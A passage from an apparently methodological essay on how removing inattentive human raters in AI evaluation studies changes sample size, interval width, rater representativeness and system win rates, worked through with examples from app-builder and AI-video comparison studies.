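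The table combines the time floor and the limit on comparisons in one row, but the time floor must have removed at least 392 of the 424 removed raters. Anyone removed by the limit had completed at least 20 comparisons, and the 424 raters completed 659 between them, so the limit can account for at most 32 of them (659 ÷ 20 = 32.95).

Even 32 is implausibly high, because it would leave only 19 comparisons for the remaining 392 people. If everyone removed had completed at least one comparison, the volume limit could have removed no more than 12 people. The "base filters" were in practice almost entirely a time floor, so they affected the data by removing people who left early. Readers can calculate the same bound for any study that publishes totals for a combined stage that includes a volume limit.

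The average number of comparisons per rater rose from 5.3 to 9.3 at this stage because, of the original 828 raters, the filter removed 424 who averaged 1.6 comparisons and kept 404 who averaged 9.3. A minimum-time filter in a timed session will almost always raise this average, because a person who leaves after three minutes can't have completed many pairs. The rise is therefore no evidence that the remaining raters are more diligent or that their answers are better.

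The table's first row counts only complete comparisons, so it leaves out some earlier losses. Ortiz and colleagues also report 9,803 occasions on which a rater saw a single app. The 4,410 complete comparisons, at two apps each, account for 8,820 of these. The other 983 presumably come from comparisons that raters started but did not finish. Each of those would include one or two such occasions, which puts the number of unfinished comparisons between 492 and 983. Many may have been cut short when the 15 minutes ran out.

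### Comparisons per system, prompt and cell

The 1,071 comparisons in which both apps appeared come to about 5.2 per rater. That looks like the 5.3 in the top row of the retention table, but the resemblance is a coincidence, because the 5.3 includes comparisons with missing apps. Counting only usable comparisons at every stage gives a fairer series:

| Stage | Comparisons with both apps | Per rater | Per cell |
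|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,703 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| After the base filters | 2,298 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| After the smoke test | 1,071 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The per-rater average on this measure fell at the smoke test, partly because raters who passed reported missing apps more often than those who failed.

A cell is one pair of systems compared on one prompt, such as Bolt against Replit on the pill reminder. The 96 prompts and three pairs of systems make 288 cells, so the final data average 3.7 comparisons per cell.

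Usable comparisons are also spread unevenly across the cells. According to the raters' reports, 73 of the 288 apps did not appear. Each app belongs to two cells, so between 74 and 146 cells contained at least one such app and probably had few usable comparisons or none. The remaining cells must have more than the average number.

Cells this small can't support a claim about a single prompt. If two apps are equally good and four raters each pick one, all four will choose the same app one time in eight. Across 288 such cells, about 36 would be unanimous by chance.

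Grouping the prompts helps less than one might hope. If the 1,071 comparisons were spread evenly over six fields and three pairs of systems, each combination would have about 60, and around 40 of those would be decisive, going by the rate of "no preference" answers on ease of use. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many decisive comparisons a study needs:

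$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the distance between the true preference and an even split, so a 60–40 preference has a δ of 0.10. A study needs about 263 decisive comparisons to have a 90% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Forty decisive comparisons are enough only for a split of about 76–24. A study of that size could easily miss a real difference between two services on, say, legal apps, and Lee warns against reading such a miss as evidence that the systems are equal.

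Precision is better for a whole pair of systems. The smallest group, Bolt against Firebase Studio, has 309 comparisons, of which roughly 200 are decisive, enough to detect a 61–39 split reliably. Before filtering, the pair had 825 usable comparisons, which would have been enough to detect a 57–43 split at the same rate of ties.

Overall, cutting the usable comparisons from 2,703 to 1,071 makes intervals about 59% wider, because width varies inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons. Whether the filtering was worthwhile depends on how much of the discarded data was noise. Careless answers pull an observed preference towards 50–50, which also makes a real difference harder to detect.

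Suppose that every comparison kept was careful, and that those removed were a mixture of coin flips and equally careful answers. Filtering then leaves the study's power unchanged if about 61% of the removed comparisons were coin flips. If the true share was higher, filtering made differences easier to detect. If it was lower, filtering made them harder to detect, because the loss of data outweighed the gain from cleaner data. A stricter filter therefore doesn't necessarily make a study more sensitive, but removing coin flips still gives a more accurate estimate of how strongly careful raters prefer a system, so an analyst may accept some loss of power.

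### Why repeated answers from one rater carry less information

All of this treats the 1,071 comparisons as independent, but they came from 205 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble one another.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), one of several recent AI studies to use it, defines it for repeated runs of the same task as the share of the variance that lies between tasks. With raters in place of tasks, ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between raters. When ρ is 0, knowing one of a rater's answers doesn't help predict that rater's next answer, and when it is 1, each rater always gives the same answer.

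To see how ρ affects precision, suppose that *k* raters each judge *m* comparisons, and that each comparison scores 1 if Firebase Studio wins and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of one score. The variance of one rater's total is *m*σ² plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers.

$$\text{Var}(\text{one rater's total}) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

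Different raters are independent of one another, so their totals' variances add up. The win rate is the grand total divided by *km*, which means dividing the variance by (*km*)²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{win rate}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the variance that *km* independent comparisons would have, and the expression in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Multiplying an interval's width by the square root of the design effect corrects the interval.

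If each rater judges one pair, the design effect is 1 and no precision is lost. As *m* grows, the information from each rater approaches that of 1/ρ independent judgements but never exceeds it. With ρ at 0.1, one rater contributes less information than ten raters who judge one pair each, however many pairs that one rater judges. Lee derives the same limit for a study in which all the judgements form one cluster, and shows that past a certain point no amount of extra data from that cluster is enough.

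Even a small ρ can substantially increase standard errors when each person gives many answers. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, had 65 participants who each completed about 12 trials, evaluating about 24 designs. Assuming a ρ of 0.05, the study calculated that its standard errors should be 47% larger than the simple formula gave.

The design effect also means that the base filters removed somewhat more information than the 15% loss of comparisons suggests, because the lost comparisons were spread over so many people. The 659 comparisons removed there came from 424 people. At ρ = 0.1, and taken on their own, they are equivalent to about 624 independent comparisons. The same number from raters who averaged 9.3 each would have come from 71 people and been equivalent to about 360.

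### Correcting a published interval

Firebase Studio's 42.5% win rate on ease of use rests on 670 of the 1,071 comparisons: 309 against Bolt and 361 against Replit. Ortiz and colleagues report a 95% interval from 38.8% to 46.3%, or about ±3.7 points. They used the Wilson method, a standard interval for a percentage, which treats every comparison as independent. (Their separate analysis of the one-app-at-a-time ratings did allow for harsh and lenient raters.)

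The 670 comparisons came from 205 raters, so *m* is about 3.3. Nobody has published ρ for this study, so the values below are assumptions chosen to show how much it could affect precision.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 670 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 546 | ±4.1 points |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 461 | ±4.5 points |

The correction is modest because each rater judged only about three pairs involving Firebase Studio. It would be larger if some raters contributed far more than others. The formula still works in that case if *m* is replaced by a weighted average, in which *mᵢ* is the number of comparisons from rater *i*:

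$$m^* = \frac{\sum m_i^2}{\sum m_i}$$

This is the average number of comparisons made by the rater of a randomly chosen comparison. Heavy raters count for more because a randomly chosen comparison is more likely to be theirs.

For example, if ten raters judge five pairs each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and their 50 comparisons are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. If nine of the raters judge one pair each and the tenth judges 41, *m\** is 33.8, the design effect is 4.3, and the 50 comparisons are equivalent to about 12 independent ones.

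Ortiz and colleagues don't report how the comparisons were distributed among the 205 raters. If the standard deviation of comparisons per rater equaled the mean, *m\** would double to about 6.5, and the interval for Firebase Studio would be ±4.7 points at ρ = 0.1 or ±5.4 at ρ = 0.2. Such an uneven distribution is unlikely, since the time floor removed the lightest contributors and the limit on comparisons removed the heaviest.

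Real data can be much more lopsided. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of people playing a cooperative game with AI partners, compared human failure rates under two conditions and found that two participants accounted for 73% of the variance and that the effective number of participants was 2.9.

Answers also resemble one another because comparisons on the same prompt in this benchmark involve the same apps. If Firebase Studio happened to build an excellent pill reminder, everyone who saw it was more likely to choose it. The 670 comparisons cover 96 prompts, or about seven per prompt, twice the number per rater. Under the same assumed correlations of 0.1 and 0.2, shared apps alone would widen the interval to ±4.7 or ±5.5 points. With a correlation of 0.1 for both raters and apps, it would be roughly ±5.1 points.

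The correction for shared apps is necessary only if a claim extends beyond these 288 apps to what the services build in general. Lee found that allowing for shared prompts made practically no difference to votes from Chatbot Arena, but visitors to that site write their own prompts, so hardly any two votes share one. The result doesn't carry over to a benchmark that reuses each prompt many times, and it doesn't cover repeated votes by the same person.

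### Resampling whole raters

An analyst who has the original file doesn't need to assume a value of ρ. The alternative is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. The important choice is what to draw. Drawing single comparisons would treat them as independent again, so the analyst should draw whole raters:

1. Draw 205 raters at random from the 205 in the data, putting each one back after the draw. Some will come up two or three times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
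2. Include every comparison by each rater drawn, and include them twice if the rater came up twice.
3. Recalculate the win rates, or refit the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. What remains is the 95% interval.

This preserves each person's answering habits, so it accounts for both the similarity between a person's answers and the unequal workloads. It also shows how often each system ranks first, which is usually what readers want to know.

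Leotta and colleagues did this in their study of AI-generated videos. They drew from 118 raters 1,000 times and recalculated how often people preferred videos from their own collection, SynthForensics. Their results also offer a rough check on the values of ρ assumed above. Against nine rival collections they had 3,532 ratings per question, about 30 per rater. Comparing the published intervals with those that independent ratings would have given, and solving the design effect for ρ, produces these estimates:

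| Question about the videos | Published interval | Interval if ratings were independent | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is of better quality? | ±2.9 points | ±1.5 points | 0.09 |
| Which is more realistic? | ±2.4 points | ±1.4 points | 0.07 |
| Which could be a fake? | ±4.1 points | ±1.6 points | 0.19 |

The third question probably has the highest value because raters could flag both videos or neither. Some raters suspect everything, and this affects all their answers. Choosing the better of two videos is less affected by such habits.

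These estimates make 0.1 a reasonable starting point for ease of use, which is also a comparative question. The true value for the app study could be higher, because ties were common and a rater who often answers "no preference" lowers every system's win rate. Estimates from other settings are scarce. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among the people whose preferences developers use to train chatbots. That paper concerns resemblance between raters who share an employer or working conditions, which would add to the resemblance within one person's answers.

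Some studies resample at the wrong level. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators, about 385 each on average, and calculated its intervals by resampling individual votes. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 20, making the votes equivalent to around 130 independent ones. The published intervals describe how precisely the study measured those seven people's preferences, but they could be several times too narrow for the preferences of viewers in general. Resampling annotators would not fully solve the problem, because seven people are too few to show how much people vary.

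Wider intervals don't necessarily change a ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals by four language models, using 200 sets of related papers with six pairs of proposals per set. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

Whether the data can separate two app builders depends on which two are compared. Firebase Studio's win rate on ease of use is 10.8 points above Bolt's. If comparisons were independent, the interval on that gap would be about ±5.7 points, taking into account that two systems can't both win the same comparison. Assuming correlations of 0.1 for both raters and apps widens the interval to about ±8 points, which still leaves Firebase Studio ahead.

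Bolt leads Replit by only 5.7 points, a difference that Ortiz and colleagues report as statistically significant. The interval around that lead is about ±5.1 if comparisons are independent. A correlation of 0.1 among each rater's answers widens it to ±5.7, as large as the lead itself, and adding the same correlation among comparisons that share an app widens it to about ±7.

This rough correction may be too harsh, because the two win rates come from the same people. A rater's habit of answering "no preference" lowers both rates, so it has little effect on the gap between them. In *The Convention Gap*, where the same participants also appeared in both conditions, the difference was 17.5 standard errors from zero when the calculation accounted for the overlap and 6.3 when it ignored it, though neither figure is very reliable with so few effective participants. Resampling whole raters accounts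 for the overlap, since each person drawn is included with their answers about every system. Doing this on the original ratings, with a second version that resamples prompts, would show whether Bolt's second place on ease of use is secure.

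## Comparing the raters kept with those removed

A retention table shows how many raters each filter removed, but not who they were. If the removed raters resembled those kept, filtering only made the results less precise. But if they were older, less expert or more often on phones, the final ranking reflects the judgments of a narrower group than the researchers recruited.

### What to compare

| Characteristic | Source | What can mislead |
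|---|---|---|
| Age, education, ethnicity, language | Opening questions or panel records | Careless raters may answer these questions carelessly too |
| Expertise | An opening question | People judge their own expertise by different standards |
| Device and screen size | The survey page's log | Phone users also differ in age and education |
| Time per comparison | The survey page's log | A time floor guarantees a difference |
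| Number of comparisons | The ratings | A completion rule or a limit guarantees a difference |
| Tie rate | The ratings | Ties depend on which pairs a rater saw |
| Answers to the same items | The ratings | Random clicking and honest dissent can look alike |

The most informative characteristics to compare are those that the filter didn't use. Raters who meet a minimum time requirement will almost always have completed more comparisons, as they had in the app-builder study, so that difference is expected. A difference in age or device would be new information, because the filter used neither.

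Tie rates vary with raters' age, as Petrova and colleagues found, and even more with the systems that raters compare. In Leotta and colleagues' study of AI-generated videos, raters answered "Equal" on overall quality about 5% of the time when the other video came from the weakest rival collection, and 33% to 36% of the time when it was real footage. Two groups that saw different pairs would therefore have different tie rates even if they judged identically. The analyst should compare tie rates pair by pair, or check that the software assigned pairs at random throughout.

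### Why the removed raters are the right comparison

Many papers compare the raters they kept with everyone they recruited. Because the recruited group includes the kept raters, this comparison understates any difference between the raters kept and those removed.

Let *r* be the share of raters removed, and let *p* be the share of a group with some characteristic, such as expertise in AI. The initial group is a mixture of the two others:

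$$p_{\text{initial}} = (1-r)\,p_{\text{kept}} + r\,p_{\text{removed}}$$

Subtracting both sides from the kept group's share gives:

$$p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{initial}} = r\,(p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{removed}})$$

The same formula holds for averages, such as mean age. If a filter removes a quarter of the raters, the usual comparison shows only a quarter of the gap between those kept and those removed.

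Leotta and colleagues published enough counts to show the effect. They recruited 159 unpaid volunteers by direct invitation and asked each to judge 35 pairs of videos. A completion rule required at least 28 pairs and removed 39 people, leaving 120. The check for pressing the same button throughout removed two more, leaving 118. The volunteers had answered three background questions before they saw any videos, so subtracting the counts for the 118 from those for all 159 shows how the 41 people removed had answered.

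| Characteristic | Initial (159) | Kept (118) | Removed (41) | Kept minus initial | Kept minus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in AI or computer vision | 81 (50.9%) | 57 (48.3%) | 24 (58.5%) | −2.6 points | −10.2 points |
| Aged 18–25 | 56 (35.2%) | 40 (33.9%) | 16 (39.0%) | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Aged 26–35 | 70 (44.0%) | 55 (46.6%) | 15 (36.6%) | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Aged 36–50 | 30 (18.9%) | 21 (17.8%) | 9 (22.0%) | −1.1 | −4.2 |
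| Not familiar with deepfakes | 12 (7.5%) | 7 (5.9%) | 5 (12.2%) | −1.6 | −6.3 |

The paper reports that the kept and initial groups differ by at most 2 percentage points on every characteristic, and concludes that screening did not bias the sample's make-up. Two of the differences are actually 2.6 points. A larger problem is that the initial group includes the kept raters, so this comparison understates how much the kept raters differ from those removed. Those two groups differ by about 10 points in expertise and in the share aged 26 to 35. The study lost 30% of its self-described experts and 22% of everyone else.

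The small numbers are still useful for measuring how much the sample's make-up changed. Experts preferred the SynthForensics videos on quality 75.0% of the time and other raters 68.2%, so a 2.6-point drop in the share of experts would change the overall win rate by about 0.2 points. But the small numbers can't show that the filters removed experts and other raters at similar rates.

That matters partly because the two groups may also differ in ways that weren't measured, such as patience or interest in the subject. It also matters to anyone who reuses the rule in a study that loses more people. If a study lost 75% of its raters, as the app-builder study did, the same 10-point gap would change the share of experts by nearly 8 points.

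When very few raters are removed, the usual comparison of the sample before and after removal is almost useless. The monitor on the HUMAINE chatbot leaderboard removed less than 1.6% of raters. Even if all of them had been over 55, the share of over-55s in the sample would have fallen by less than 1.6 points. A reader who saw only the before and after figures would probably conclude that the monitor removed raters of all ages at similar rates.

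A study with several filters needs a separate comparison for each, between the raters that filter removed and those who passed it. Leotta and colleagues lost 41 people, 39 of whom had stopped too early, so the table above mainly describes quitters and is no use for describing the two who pressed one button throughout. The exact completion threshold probably mattered little. The 118 kept raters together missed only nine ratings, so requiring all 35 pairs would have removed at most nine more people.

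### How much a small group can show

A 10-point gap sounds large, but it rests on only 41 removed raters. The standard error of a difference between two shares is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{kept}}(1-p_{\text{kept}})}{n_{\text{kept}}} + \frac{p_{\text{removed}}(1-p_{\text{removed}})}{n_{\text{removed}}}}$$

The share of experts was 10.2 percentage points higher in the removed group than in the kept group, with a standard error of 9.0 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about −7 to +28 points, so the completion rule may have removed experts at a much higher rate than other people, at the same rate, or at a slightly lower one. The 10.0-point gap for ages 26 to 35 has a similar interval, from −7 to +27.

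A significance test on the expertise gap gives a *p*-value of about 0.26, which many papers would report as "no significant difference". In a study of this size, that result is very weak evidence that the groups are alike, though readers tend to take the phrase to mean that they are. If the true gap were 10 points, the test would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,000 recruits at the same removal rate.

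The precision of this comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The smoke test in the app-builder study kept about 200 raters and removed about 200. Even with background data on all of them, the difference between the groups in the share with a common characteristic would have had a margin of error of about 10 points.

To claim that the two groups are similar, a researcher should first decide how large a gap would be tolerable, say 10 points, and then check whether the whole interval lies inside that range. Here it doesn't. Many other evaluations will also fail this test, which means they were too small to show whether the groups are similar.

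Percentage points also make it hard to compare one characteristic with another. A 6-point gap is small for something half the raters have in common and large for something that only one in twelve has. A standardized difference deals with this by dividing the gap by the typical spread of the characteristic:

$$d = \frac{p_{\text{removed}} - p_{\text{kept}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{\text{removed}}(1-p_{\text{removed}}) + p_{\text{kept}}(1-p_{\text{kept}})\right]}}$$

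For a numerical characteristic such as age in years, the top line is the difference between the two means and the bottom line is the square root of the average of the two variances. In the video study, ignoring signs, the results are:

| Characteristic | Gap between kept and removed | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|
| Not familiar with deepfakes | 6.3 points | 0.22 |
| Expertise in AI or computer vision | 10.2 points | 0.21 |
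| Aged 26–35 | 10.0 points | 0.20 |
| Aged 18–25 | 5.1 points | 0.11 |
| Aged 36–50 | 4.2 points | 0.10 |

Unfamiliarity with deepfakes moves to the top of the list, although its gap in points is smaller than the gaps for expertise and for ages 26 to 35. (It also rests on just five removed people.)

Unlike a *p*-value, a standardized difference doesn't automatically shrink or grow with the size of the study, so it better describes how different two groups are. A common rule of thumb, which suits large samples, treats anything below 0.1 as negligible. With groups of 118 and 41, a filter that removed people at random would produce a standardized difference above 0.1 more than half the time, so the values reported earlier aren't proof of bias either. It is best to report the standardized difference alongside the gap and its interval.

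### Who tends to fail attention checks

Survey researchers have compared the participants they keep with those they remove for longer than AI evaluators have, and usually with larger samples. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested members of the German Internet Panel, which randomly samples the general population aged 16 to 75 rather than letting people sign up, as most commercial panels do.

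The researchers put their check inside an ordinary-looking question about a hypothetical referendum on Germany leaving the European Union. The text before the question told people not to answer it and to click on the panel's logo in the corner instead. The logo appears on every page and normally does nothing, so people had no reason to click on it unless they had read the instruction. The researchers also varied the length of the text at random.

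Attention depended closely on the length of the text. It also varied with age, gender, education, panel experience and device. Rettig and Blom conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the remaining sample, and recommend shorter questions instead. Answering speed was strongly related to attention, but no fixed cutoff separated attentive from inattentive people well, because some fast readers had read everything.

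Their review of earlier work shows how unsettled the details are:

| Proposed pattern | Studies that found it | Studies that found little, none or a mixed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people are less attentive | 5 | 2 |
| People with less education are less attentive | 4 | 2 |
| Men are less attentive than women | 3 | 3 |

Counting studies is crude because it ignores their size and the difficulty of their checks, but age and education seem more likely than other traits to predict who fails. An early, much-cited study by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found differences by age and gender but, as Rettig and Blom note, barely any by education. It also found that Black respondents were more likely to fail. Evidence on survey experience conflicts as well. One study in the review found slightly better attention among people who had taken surveys before, while two found that experienced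 panel members answered less carefully.

Nearly all of that earlier work used commercial panels, students or other groups that don't represent a population. Rettig and Blom count this as a weakness, which it is for claims about the general public. But paid raters of AI systems come from much the same commercial panels, so the older, messier evidence may apply to them better than the German result does.

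Some of these differences may come from the check's design rather than from the raters. YouGov examined an attention check in a survey that 61% of people answered on a mobile device. Removing one line break from the check significantly raised the pass rate on small screens, after controlling for age, ethnicity, gender and education. Phone users were also more likely to be young, on lower incomes or less educated. A layout fault that affects only phones can therefore remove more of these people, even though they are as careful as anyone else. Comparing pass rates by device takes little effort, and a large gap is a reason to look at the check on a phone before concluding that the raters were careless.

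Language can have a similar effect, because most checks partly test reading. A careful rater who works in a second language may miss an instruction in the middle of a long paragraph. A study offered in several languages, such as Leotta and colleagues' survey in English and Italian, can compare removal rates across versions. If one version has far more failures, a poor translation is at least as likely to be the cause as careless raters.

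These findings mostly concern checks on reading. A filter that compares raters with one another may remove different people. On video quality, Leotta and colleagues found that raters aged 18 to 25 agreed with one another more than those aged 36 to 50 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 against 0.20), and experts agreed more than non-experts (0.29 against 0.23). The researchers chose not to screen by consensus. If they had, they might have lost more of their older and less expert raters. The older group had only 21 people, so this is only a reason to check for such an effect.

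### What the removed raters' answers reveal

Where a study has no background data, the answers themselves can still show whether the removed raters behaved differently. In the app-builder study, each rater reported whether each app had appeared on screen. Ortiz and colleagues give running totals for these reports, and subtracting one stage from the next separates the groups:

| Raters | Said a single app had appeared | Comparisons in which both apps appeared |
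|---|---|---|
| Removed by the base filters | 1,076 of 1,396 (77.1%) | 405 of 659 (61.5%) |
| Removed by the smoke test | 3,317 of 4,103 (80.8%) | 1,227 of 1,765 (69.5%) |
| Kept | 2,953 of 4,304 (68.6%) | 1,071 of 1,986 (53.9%) |

The base filters mostly removed people who left early. These people reported working apps slightly more often than the raters who passed the filters (77.1% against 74.6%), so blank pages don't look like the main reason they left. However, someone who met a blank page and closed the tab without answering would have left no record of it.

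The smoke test produced a much bigger gap, 12 points on single apps. The published totals fell by only 6 points, from 74.6% to 68.6%, because the filter removed about half the reports and the formula therefore halves the gap.

Part of this gap is built in. Passing the smoke test meant saying "no" to a page that had failed to load, so people who habitually click "yes" would fail it and would also report more working apps later. A fairer test is whether the removed raters could tell one service from another. The researchers had run a separate automated check of which apps loaded:

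| Service | Apps that loaded in the automated check | "Appeared", kept raters | "Appeared", raters who failed the smoke test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 64.6% | 66.6% | 80.9% |
| Replit | 75.0% | 70.2% | 80.2% |
| Firebase Studio | 84.4% | 69.1% | 81.5% |

Bolt's apps failed most often in the automated check. Kept raters reported fewer working apps for Bolt than for the other two, while the removed raters' reports hardly varied among the three. This suggests many of the removed raters weren't looking closely at the screen, which supports the smoke test.

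The support is only moderate. Firebase Studio led in the automated check but not in the kept raters' reports, perhaps because, as Ortiz and colleagues suggest, some of its apps loaded too slowly or displayed badly, which a machine might overlook. The removed raters also said "no" about a fifth of the time, so they weren't all pressing "yes" by reflex. With the original file, an analyst could compare each rater's reports with the automated results for the same apps. This would help separate inattentive raters from those who misunderstood the first task, without using anyone's preferences.

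### When the removed raters left no background data

Ortiz and colleagues collected background data from 999 people. They could not describe the backgrounds of the 205 raters whose judgments they used for their ranking, because anonymization prevented them from matching the background records to those raters' IDs.

Data on the whole crowd are a poor guide to the fifth who were kept. Of the 999 people, 96 called themselves experts or professional developers. If the 205 kept raters were all among the 999, anywhere from none to 47% of them could have been in this category. Women made up 53% of the 999, but the kept raters could in principle have been all women or have included none. The paper argues that consistent results from such a varied pool suggest that no single group of users drove them. This argument holds only if the kept raters were similarly varied, which nobody can now check.

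The 999 people who gave background details also outnumber the 828 at the top of the retention table, so at least 171 of them are missing from that count, presumably because they left before finishing a comparison. Even less is known about them than about the other lost raters.

The simplest remedy is to ask a few background questions before the first comparison, as Leotta and colleagues did. Long questionnaires can drive raters away, though. In the truth-judging task described earlier, more than half of those who dropped out left straight after the opening questionnaire. Three or four questions that the analyst intends to use are probably enough. Leotta and colleagues left out gender, citing the European principle of collecting no more personal data than the research requires. That is a respectable choice, but it means that nobody can tell whether their filters removed more men than women.

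With panel records, researchers don't need to ask the extra questions. Petrova and colleagues recruited separately for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, so they knew something about each person before the conversation began. Researchers with this information can calculate a removal rate for every group that counts even the people who quit on the first page.

Another advantage of records made before the study is that a careless rater hasn't just clicked through them. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein reanalysed a survey experiment on how a habit of agreeing with statements inflates estimates of belief in conspiracies. After they corrected a small coding error, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to have this habit most strongly. Cruz and colleagues treat this puzzling result as a warning about low-quality online data. One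 possible explanation is that people who agree to anything also claim qualifications they don't have.

Random answering could also create a false difference between kept and removed raters. Suppose that 20% of both groups are actually experts, but half of the removed raters answer the yes-or-no question about expertise at random. The removed group will then appear to contain 35% experts, and the filter will seem to remove experts disproportionately, even though the difference comes entirely from random answers.

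If privacy rules require the researchers to separate background answers from ratings, they can still save a summary first:

1. Run the filters while the two files are still linked, and give each rater a code for the first filter they failed, or for "kept".
2. Copy the code, but not the rater's ID, into the file of background answers.
3. Count the raters in each age bracket, level of expertise and so on for each code.
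4. Merge any category with fewer than about five people, since very small counts can identify someone.
5. Delete the link between the files.

This takes little time, but the order matters because the researchers can't repeat the first step once the link is gone. If they might still change a threshold, they should keep the link until the rules are final, or save a separate pass or fail for each filter so that they can rebuild the table under different rules.

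## How removing raters changes the result

Removing raters who answered at random makes real differences between systems look larger. If the removed raters answered sincerely but preferred different systems from the remaining raters, removing them changes whose preferences the ranking reflects, and may change which system comes first. Most filters probably remove some raters of both kinds.

### What random answers do to a win rate

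Suppose careful raters choose system A over system B with probability *p*, and a share *s* of all comparisons comes from people clicking at random. If the study allows no ties, a random click favours A half the time, so A's observed win rate is:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{2}$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

$$p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

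If careful raters choose A 60% of the time and 30% of all answers are random, A wins 57% of comparisons, and its lead over an even split falls from 10 points to 7. Removing every random answer restores the 60%.

Random answers shrink a system's lead but never reverse it, so if system A's win rate against system B moves from 48% to 52.5% after filtering, removing random answers can't be the reason. Either the change is due to chance or the removed raters favored B more than the remaining raters did.

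Random answers also shrink the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores, and they shrink large gaps by a bigger proportion than small ones. When 30% of answers are random, the score gap for a 60% preference shrinks by 30% (from 0.41 to 0.28), while the gap for a 90% preference shrinks by 42% (from 2.20 to 1.27). A filter that removes random answers will therefore widen the gaps on a leaderboard, most of all between its top and bottom.

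The formula changes when raters can declare a tie. On the five-point scale that Ortiz and colleagues used, a random click favours each app two times in five and lands on "no preference" the rest of the time. Their win rates count a tie as a win for neither side, so random clicking pulls every system towards 40% instead of 50%. Mixing 30% random clicks into their final results for ease of use would have this effect:

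| System | Published win rate | With 30% random clicks added |
|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 42.5% | 41.8% |
| Bolt | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Replit | 26.0% | 30.2% |

Replit gains four points and Firebase Studio loses less than one. If a weak system does better in the unfiltered data of a study like this, the removed raters may not have preferred it.

Some careless raters give the same answer every time instead of choosing at random. Someone who always picks the left side has the same effect as a random rater if the page shuffles which system appears there, but otherwise favours whichever system appears on the left more often. Someone who always answers "no preference" lowers every system's win rate.

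### When the gain outweighs the lost data

A filter that removes random answers makes the lead larger but the estimate less precise. Near an even split, the standard error of a win rate from *n* independent comparisons is about 1/(2√*n*). Dividing the lead by the standard error measures how clearly the study can detect it. Before filtering, that ratio is:

$$2\sqrt{n}\,(1-s)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

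If the filter keeps a share *r* of the comparisons and removes every random one, the ratio becomes:

$$2\sqrt{rn}\,\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second ratio is larger when √*r* exceeds 1 − *s*, which gives the break-even rule:

$$s > 1-\sqrt{r}$$

The smoke test in the app-builder study kept 1,071 of 2,298 usable comparisons, or 47%. It therefore made differences easier to detect only if more than about 32% of those 2,298 comparisons were random. Since it removed 53% of them, about 59% of the removed comparisons had to be random. (The figure of 61% given earlier, for both filtering stages together, comes from the same rule.)

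| Share of comparisons kept | Share of all comparisons that must be random | Share of removed comparisons that must be random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 51% |
| 75% | 13% | 54% |
| 50% | 29% | 59% |
| 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 68% | 76% |

The last column equals 1/(1 + √*r*), which is always more than half. A mild filter is worthwhile if slightly more than half of what it removes is random, but for a harsh filter that share must be much higher.

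One assumption behind the rule is that the filter removes every random answer. If a share *t* of the remaining comparisons is random, the condition becomes (1 − *t*)√*r* > 1 − *s*. With 10% of the kept comparisons random, the smoke test's threshold rises from 32% to 39%. Random clickers rarely pass that test, but someone who takes the first task seriously and then stops trying will pass.

The rule also treats comparisons as independent, which matters little here because the number of usable comparisons per rater was similar before and after the smoke test (5.7 and 5.2). An intraclass correlation of 0.1 lowers the threshold by about one point.

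The most doubtful assumption is that the careful raters whom the filter removes by mistake have the same preferences as those it keeps.

### When the removed raters prefer a different system

Suppose 60% of raters choose system A over system B 60% of the time. The other 40% use phones, where A's pages look cramped, and choose A only 30% of the time. All raters are careful and judge the same number of pairs. A wins 48% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), so B is ahead.

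Now suppose an attention check displays badly on phones, so that 60% of the computer users pass but only 30% of the phone users do:

| | Computer users | Phone users | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters before the check | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| How often they choose A | 60% | 30% | 48% before the check |
| Share who pass | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Share of raters after the check | 75% | 25% | 100% |
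| A's win rate after the check | 60% | 30% | 52.5% |

System A now leads, though nobody has changed their mind and the check removed no careless raters, because there were none.

If *q* is each rater's chance of passing and *p* is how often that rater chooses A, the size of the shift follows from how the two vary together:

$$\text{change in A's win rate} = \frac{\text{Cov}(q,\,p)}{\text{average of } q}$$

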